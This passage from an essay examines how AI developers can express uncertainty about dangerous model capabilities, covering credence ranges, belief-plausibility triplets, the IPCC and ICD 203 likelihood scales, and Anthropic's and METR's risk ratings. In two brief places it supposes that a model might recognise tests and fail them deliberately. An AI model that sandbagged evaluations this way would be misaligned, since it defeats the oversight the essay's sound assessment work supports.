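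When the range does straddle the cut-off, the developer can work out what it needs to learn. With a prior of 20%, a model's failure on the tests brings the credence below 5% only if the probability that the tests would miss a real capability is below about 21%. With a prior of 50%, that probability has to be below about 5%. So the developer needs to know the miss probability, and can investigate it by running the tests on a model already known to have a comparable ability. It also needs evidence about the prior, such as how earlier models of similar general ability performed in laboratory trials. Gathering either kind of evidence would be a better use of its money than another few hundred attempts at the same tasks.

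Sometimes the developer has to decide before it can get this evidence, in which case it can compare how much each mistake might cost. The earlier example put needless safeguards at $1 million and a missed capability at $19 million. With those figures, applying the safeguards would cost about $0.5 million more on average than leaving them off if the right credence is 2.4%, but about $5.6 million less if it is 33%. A developer that wants to limit its largest possible regret should therefore apply the safeguards. This rule gives great influence to whoever sets the upper end of the range, since lowering it from 33% to 7% would reverse the answer.

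Critics worry that a wide range will become an excuse for doing nothing. An executive who wants to release the model can quote the 2.4%, and nobody can prove her wrong. The developer can prevent this by saying in advance which end of the range triggers its safeguards. Using the lower end would let the developer save money by staying ignorant. Using the upper end means that a developer that knows little about its model must apply the safeguards, which gives it a reason to pay for better evidence. But it also rewards the developer for reporting a narrower range than the evidence supports.

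### Separate figures for belief and plausibility

Readers still can't tell from a range whether it is wide because evidence is missing or because the evidence conflicts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a claim separately from the strength of the evidence against it. The method comes from the decades-old theory of belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory.

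Lohn explains the theory with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Belief means the strength of the evidence in favour, so her belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against, which is 2/6 for the two blank sides, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Lohn writes this as a triplet of evidence for, evidence against and ignorance, which always add up to one. Here the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

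According to Lohn, an ordinary probability is the evidence for a claim divided by the total evidence for and against it. For the die, that is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3, which is also the share of stars among the sides she has seen.

Lohn writes about the risk of an AI catastrophe and doesn't apply triplets to claims about what a model can do. But they fit such claims fairly well, because failed tests and missing tests mean different things. Suppose an assessor is considering whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. She thinks its failed tests are fairly good evidence that it hasn't, gives slight weight to one worrying laboratory result, and knows that nobody has tested several important steps. Her triplet might be [0.05, 0.60, 0.35], which puts her belief that the model has crossed the threshold at 0.05 and the plausibility at 0.05 + 0.35, or 0.40.

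Lohn's formula turns this triplet into a probability of 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. An assessor who had barely tested the model might give [0.01, 0.12, 0.87], which also comes to about 8%. But the plausibility is 0.40 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A regulator who saw only the two 8% figures would not know that one developer had tested thoroughly for the capability and the other had barely tested for it.

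These figures also help explain company verdicts. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is making a claim about plausibility, while one that says a model has crossed a threshold is making one about belief. Plausibility can be high while belief is low, so the first claim may be right when the second is not.

Triplets may also show where people disagree. Lohn discusses a study in which one group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. He shows that both groups could have the same belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against extinction is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that these were the groups' real views, which no one can recover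 from the probabilities alone.

The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the proposal for capability claims. An assessor who divides the evidence for a capability by the total evidence for and against it is assuming that what she doesn't know will turn out like what she does know. That may be reasonable for the unseen sides of a die, but developers often run the easiest tests first, and the untested steps of making a weapon may not resemble the tested ones. If she instead split her ignorance equally between the two possibilities, [0.05, 0.60, 0.35] would give 22.5% rather than 8%. A developer with a cut-off of 10% would apply stronger safeguards at 22.5% but not at 8%.

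### Combining evidence that conflicts

The theory gets harder to use when experts disagree. Suppose a biologist gives the triplet [0.05, 0.60, 0.35] for the fictional model and an AI researcher gives [0.50, 0.10, 0.40]. To combine them, an analyst multiplies each of the biologist's figures by each of the AI researcher's. Two of the products pair one expert's evidence for the claim with the other's evidence against it. Their sum, 0.305, measures the conflict between the experts.

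Lohn describes three ways to finish the calculation. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to one. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling skips the cross-multiplication and takes a kind of average, and Lohn recommends it for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

| Method | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
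|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.32, 0.48, 0.20] | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Yager's rule | [0.22, 0.34, 0.45] | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0.20, 0.32, 0.48] | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Dempster's rule gives the two experts a combined ignorance of 0.20, lower than their separate figures of 0.35 and 0.40, even though they contradict each other. Under Yager's rule, their disagreement raises the combined figure above both separate ones. An analyst can therefore also steer the result by choosing the rule.

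The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when conflict is extreme. Suppose two evaluators are explaining why a model failed its tests. One is 99% certain that it lacks the skill, the other is 99% certain that the testers prompted it badly, and each gives the remaining 1% to deliberate failure. Deliberate failure is the only explanation that neither has excluded, so Dempster's rule assigns it a probability of 100%. Yager's rule would leave them almost completely ignorant, which seems much more sensible.

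Dempster's and Yager's rules can overstate belief when experts agree, because both assume that each expert contributes independent evidence. Suppose ten reviewers read about the same laboratory result, and each gives [0.2, 0, 0.8], meaning that the result slightly supports the claim and nothing counts against it. Either rule raises their combined belief to 0.89, although they all rely on one result. Most outside reviewers of a new model rely on the developer's own tests, so this mistake would be easy to make.

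Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give varied and paradoxical results, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also warns that once experts' conflicting judgments are combined, belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on a probability. Experts have had more practice with probabilities, so he does not claim that they will give more accurate answers in this form. His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly. Developers could get much of that benefit by publishing each assessor's triplet without combining them.

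### When the range itself is too narrow

Publishing a range doesn't ensure that it is wide enough. In the 1970s, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a large American study, estimated the probabilities of nuclear reactor accidents and gave error bounds. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed it in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to a summary by the NRC, which had commissioned the review, the group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

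Lewis made the same distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He praised the study's method. He also said his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. These two judgments are consistent, because a reviewer can see that a study omits a source of error without knowing whether that error made the estimate too high or too low.

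The nuclear industry's analysts disagreed about how serious the problem was. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. But *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article comparing the study's predictions with experience from working reactors, cites an Electric Power Research Institute report that described the bounds as perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much. After the Lewis Committee's review, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

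Assessors of AI models could easily repeat this mistake. The range from 2.4% to 33% assumes a miss probability between 0.1 and 0.5. If a model can recognise tests and fail them deliberately, the miss probability might be 0.9. With a prior of 50%, the upper end would then rise to 47%. A narrow range may do more harm than a single number, because readers will assume that the assessors have already allowed for their uncertainty.

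### Endpoints, midpoints and scores

A critic can ask why the range should end at 33% rather than 30% or 40%, since it seems odd that evidence too weak to support one exact number should support two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a regress problem, because someone unsure of the endpoints could demand a range for each, then for the ends of those ranges. Its practical answer is that a description of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. For a developer, this means rounding the range to "roughly 2% to a third" and checking whether moving either end a little would change the decision.

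Readers may also replace the range with its midpoint. The midpoint of 2.4% and 33% is about 18%, a figure that no assessor or calculation produced. A reader who worked in odds could get a different middle, because the endpoints are about 1 to 40 and 1 to 2, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 9, or 10%. A developer that has a best estimate should therefore publish it with the range, so that readers don't have to invent one.

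Ranges of credences are also hard to check against outcomes. When experts give ranges for a measured quantity, such as a benchmark score, a reviewer can count how often the true value falls inside. But a capability claim turns out true or false, so the outcome is 0 or 100%, never a value between 2.4% and 33%. Reviewers can score single probabilities with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which an assessor expects the best score only if she reports what she believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Philosophers have proposed weaker substitutes, but for now a developer that wants a track record should give a single credence alongside its range.

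### Whether ranges cost trust

Developers may fear that giving a range will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants. Participants read statements about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a mention of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A statement in words that the figure might be higher or lower tended to reduce trust more.

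This is encouraging for developers, but the experiments used measured quantities from official or scientific sources, and readers could treat the range as an ordinary margin of error. A range of credences from 2.4% to 33% is far wider relative to its midpoint, and it comes from a source with a commercial interest in the answer. Readers might also trust it because they mistake it for a sampling interval. As with a single credence, the label should be in the same sentence as the figures: "Depending on how often our tests miss a real capability, and on how likely we thought it beforehand, we put the probability between about 2% and a third."

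## Likelihood words and confidence levels

A developer could write that a dangerous capability is "unlikely" instead of giving a range of percentages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, and that most avoid exact figures because these can imply false precision. But a word is useful only if writers and readers give it roughly the same meaning, and American intelligence analysts discovered in 1951 that they did not.

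### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, an official estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

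Other phrases caused the same problem. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey published by the CIA, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. A panel assessing an AI model could easily repeat the board's mistake. One assessor might put the probability of a dangerous capability at 5% and another at 70%, and both might sign a statement calling it "a real possibility".

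Kent and a colleague tried to standardize the meanings of likelihood words. They first assigned odds to eleven expressions, but decided that the distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for the evidence analysts usually had. Their second table had only five levels, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues still objected, and one accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

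Kent kept "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts could not estimate. He wanted them to use it without modifiers such as "serious", which suggest odds without stating any. He also warned that readers who had seen too many trivial "possibles" might ignore an important one. Companies use "cannot rule out" in their verdicts much as Kent used "possible".

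### Two official scales

Two organisations have since published scales that their authors must use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted the bands in the first half of the table. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to apply them. American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

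| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

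The two scales define several of the same words differently. The IPCC's bands overlap, so "unlikely" sets only an upper limit, and an author who puts an event's probability at 7% may call it either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The ICD 203 bands do not overlap, so "unlikely" also sets a lower limit. A developer that used the word in this sense would be admitting at least a one-in-five chance that its model was dangerous. The earlier panel of five assessors, whose average was 37.2%, would have to write "unlikely" under ICD 203 and "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. A developer therefore has to say which scale it is using.

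Neither scale was designed for dangers that justify action at very low probabilities. ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%, but a developer could reasonably set its cut-off for stronger safeguards at 0.1%. A developer with a cut-off of 5% could use the ICD 203 terms, because two of the bands meet at 5%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" would leave readers unsure whether the probability was above or below that cut-off. A developer that writes its own scale should put the edges of the bands at its cut-offs.

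Both systems also rate the support for a judgment. IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but no formula determines the level. Authors must also explain in the text how they reached their ratings.

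The IPCC expects authors to give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then omit the confidence level. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their ratings of the evidence and agreement. They must not write "about as likely as not" merely because they don't know.

Under the IPCC's guidance, a developer could often say very little about a borderline model. Suppose the model has failed some tests, nobody has run a laboratory trial, and the assessors' credences range from 5% to 70%. An IPCC author would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. The IPCC therefore partly agrees with critics of stated probabilities, because it accepts that some evidence does not justify any figure. But the developer still has to decide what to do with the model, and this description gives it no credence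 to compare with a cut-off.

ICD 203 lets analysts pair a likelihood with a lower confidence level. Likelihood refers to the event, and confidence refers to the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. They should also explain the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, which developments would change it.

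The separation has not worked well. A paper completed in 2019 (National Intelligence University, 2024) describes years of confusion among analysts and their readers. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required confidence levels but did not define them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Moving the two statements into separate sentences in 2015 did not end the confusion. A deeper difficulty, according to the paper, is that the factors that matter for a confidence level matter equally for a likelihood.

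### Why confidence changes what to do

Suppose the two teams from the earlier example are assessing different models, and each puts the probability that its model has crossed a biological threshold at 30%. Both call this unlikely, one with high confidence after a year of laboratory trials and the other with low confidence after an afternoon of prompting. Each developer can release its model now or hold it back. Holding back a harmless model would cost $10 million, and releasing a dangerous one would cost $15 million, so holding back has the lower expected cost if the probability of danger is above 10/25, or 40%.

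If both developers have to decide today, both should release, because at a 30% probability the expected cost is $4.5 million for releasing and $7 million for holding back. The confidence level doesn't change this calculation.

Confidence does matter if each developer can wait for one more trial. The confident team expects the result to move its credence to 33% or 29%. Both figures are below 40%, so the developer would release the model anyway, and the trial is worth nothing for this decision. The other team sees a 25% chance that the result will raise its credence to 75% and a 75% chance that it will lower its credence to 15%. The developer would hold the model back at 75%, at an expected cost of $2.5 million, and release it at 15%, at an expected cost of $2.25 million. Weighted by their chances, these costs average about $2.3 million, compared with $4.5 million without the trial. The developer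 should wait if the trial and the delay together cost less than about $2.2 million.

In practice, a developer can act on an estimate of "unlikely, high confidence". If the confidence is low, the developer should look for easy ways to learn more and prefer steps it can reverse. Stating what would change the judgment conveys this more directly than giving a confidence level.

Some pairings of likelihood and confidence make little sense. The National Intelligence University gives the example of analysts who call an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that judgment. If the evidence is poor, they should not be almost certain. Likewise, a team that has barely tested a model should rarely call a dangerous capability "very unlikely", unless it has strong evidence of another kind, such as poor results from much larger models.

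A developer can also raise its confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues note that if a safety case claims a system poses no cyber risk, confidence in the argument may be fairly low. The developer can be more confident in a claim that the probability of a given amount of damage is below some figure. The same test results might therefore justify high confidence that the probability of a dangerous capability is below 45% but only low confidence that it is below 5%. A company that publishes the first statement will sound surer than one that publishes the second, even if they have the same evidence.

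### How readers interpret the IPCC's terms

A scale is useful only if readers know it, and most readers of the IPCC's reports do not interpret the terms in the IPCC's scale as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the report's authors meant.

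One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the IPCC's numerical ranges beside each term, and a fourth saw narrower ranges. The results table combines the groups with and without numbers in the text.

| Term | IPCC's definition | Median reading without numbers | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
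| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the median reader did not distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". If a developer's reports use both terms to mark different levels of danger, readers may miss the difference. Printing the numbers clearly helped, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%.

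The table of definitions helped much less. For these four terms, readers who could open it gave ranges wholly within the IPCC's in 13.5% of cases, compared with 6.1% for readers who had no definitions. If a developer defines "unlikely" only in a glossary, the definition will probably do little to change how readers interpret the word.

Readers had particular trouble with the low terms. Some test sentences paired "unlikely" with "not", as in the claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent, and the double negative may have confused readers. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the same data and found that negative wording in the probability phrases made lay readers' judgments worse. This is awkward for developers, who mostly want to say that a capability is unlikely.

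Kent pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader who sees "improbable" will probably read it much more negatively than the writer intends. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors consider stating both sides, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A developer could similarly write that its model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but that there is at least a one-in-five chance it has.

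A larger study, reported by Budescu, found the same pattern in almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, and in every sample they interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers beside the words again brought the readings closer to the official definitions. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

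An alternative is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from evidence of how people use the words. They found that readers understood these scales better than those of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence bodies. For the IPCC's terms, they took the cut-offs from American participants and checked them against Australian and British readings of the same eight sentences. Budescu says about 40% of those readings fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

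Basing a scale of likelihood words on ordinary usage has limited value for dangerous capabilities. Ordinary readers use "very unlikely" for a much wider range than 0 to 10%, so the scale would have to widen that band. The term would be easier to understand, but it would not distinguish a 2% probability from a 12% one. A developer with a cut-off of 5% needs that distinction, so it has to give figures at such low probabilities.

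These studies tested members of the public, many of whom had probably never read an IPCC report. Regulators who see the same scale every month may learn it, although Kent's board members worked with such phrases for a living and still disagreed about what they meant.

### Whether bands remove false precision

Defining a likelihood word as a range, as in "unlikely (20–45%)", answers the milder complaint about false precision, because the writer isn't claiming to know the probability to a tenth of a percentage point. Friedman, Baker and colleagues also found that rounding political forecasts to the seven ICD 203 bands lost little accuracy.

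Probability bands do not answer the more serious complaint, that the evidence justifies no number at all. They also move some of the false precision to their edges. Under ICD 203, an assessor whose credence rises from 19% to 21% has to change "very unlikely" to "unlikely", which suggests an important change, but a rise from 21% to 44% changes nothing in the published statement.

The IPCC treats the boundaries between its likelihood terms as "fuzzy", so an author with a credence of 34% need not worry about whether to write "unlikely". Fuzzy boundaries work less well when a company has promised to act at a certain level, because somebody must then decide which side of the boundary a borderline model is on.

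Narrower bands bring back the problem of false precision. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges beside the IPCC's terms gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", their typical range shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. The researchers welcomed this because it lets authors show when their evidence is better. But readers would have responded the same way if the evidence had been no better. A developer that prints "25–35%" when its assessors can support only "20–45%" will therefore make readers too sure.

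Reviewers can check defined likelihood words against outcomes, which is a clear advantage over undefined ones. If an assessor calls 100 claims "unlikely" in the ICD 203 sense and all of them resolve, between about 20 and 45 should prove true. "Serious possibility" has no defined range, so reviewers could not mark the assessor wrong for applying it to the same claims.

### What AI developers and reviewers do

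AI developers have no common scale for likelihood. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, allows them to estimate risks as a percentage (quantitative), a score or band (semi-quantitative) or a word (qualitative). Developers therefore don't have to invent figures they can't support, but two companies can both write "unlikely" and mean very different things.

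Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in safety cases for frontier AI. They contrast this with car electronics and aircraft software, where standards set out how much safety work a given level of risk requires.

Company reports also rate risks as "very low", a phrase that combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this rating to the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed but didn't attach a probability to the phrase. Its review came closest to defining it when it recommended a "<1% chance" option for the staff survey, as nearer to "very low". But that option concerned what the model could do within three months, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe would alarm most people. The limit in the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues was one in ten million per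 year, 100,000 times lower than 1%.

The lack of a definition matters most when a rating changes, as when Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Unless a company publishes a probability range for each word, readers can't tell whether such a change means the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. "Very low" is also easy to misread beside a confidence level, because it is reassuring when it describes risk but worrying when it describes confidence.

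METR's review of Anthropic's report separates judgments in a more useful way. METR gave each main claim up to three ratings, for whether the reasoning supported the claim (analytical rigor), whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly (adequacy of information), and whether METR believed the claim. METR agreed that the risk was very low and rated the information sufficient, but found significant issues with the reasoning. It was uncertain about a supporting claim that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low.

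A single grade would have hidden this combination. Readers who saw only "agree" might have concluded that Anthropic had made its case, and those who saw only "significant issues" might have thought the model was dangerous. Separate ratings also show a developer what to fix. In its updated review, METR dropped the complaint about the missing survey response, which concerned the adequacy of information, but still found significant issues with the reasoning.

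The ratings are less independent than they look, because METR's grade for Anthropic's reasoning depended partly on what METR had learned elsewhere, such as from its own tests. METR reserves its worst grade, "critical", for problems serious enough to make it disagree strongly with the report's main conclusion. It says that with no outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. A stricter system would grade the argument as if the reviewer knew nothing else. METR's third rating, "agree", also has no probability range attached, so it could mean that METR was 80% or 99% sure.

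### One finding as a combined statement

A developer could combine the best features of these systems in one short statement. This one is about the fictional model whose assessors put the probability of a dangerous capability at 30%:

> Our seven assessors judge it unlikely (20–45%) that the model has crossed our biological threshold. Their confidence is low, mainly because nobody has tested whether the model helps novices in a laboratory. A trial of this will finish in March. If novices with the model do clearly better than those without it, the assessors expect to raise their estimate to about 75%. Otherwise, they expect to lower it to about 15%.

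The first sentence gives the likelihood word and its probability band, and the second gives the confidence level and the main reason for doubt. Separating likelihood from confidence in this way follows ICD 203. The rest covers what would change the judgment.

The objection that such numbers have no firm basis still applies, because the band depends on the same prior and miss probability as the single figure did. An IPCC author might refuse to give a band at all. But readers of the statement can see the weakness and its cause, which a bare "30%" would hide. Critics will also have something to check in March.

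The developer can still steer the result, and has more ways to do so. It could persuade a panel to lower its estimate from 21% to 19% so that the result counts as "very unlikely", call its confidence "moderate" because nobody has defined the term, or name a minor reason for doubt and leave out a serious one. But it gains nothing by lowering the figure from 35% to 30%, because both are in the same band. Publishing the scale and the criteria for each confidence level beforehand would limit the remaining choices. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their own assessments before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They advise authors to watch for estimates that stay too close to earlier ones, which is especially relevant to a developer that assesses a slightly better model every few weeks.

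The statement deals best with the objection that readers mistake judgments for measurements. It names the assessors in the same sentence as the figures, and the experiments suggest that printing the band beside the word will help readers. Some will still take "20–45%" for a margin of error, and others will stop reading at "unlikely". Because likelihood and confidence are in separate sentences, a journalist can also easily quote the first without the second. Kent's office once faced a similar risk, that tables of speculative figures about another country's nuclear weapons might be separated from the written warnings. It printed a notice in red across the tables, telling readers not to use them without the full warning. A developer could similarly put "low confidence" in the heading above the statement and in every table that repeats the band.
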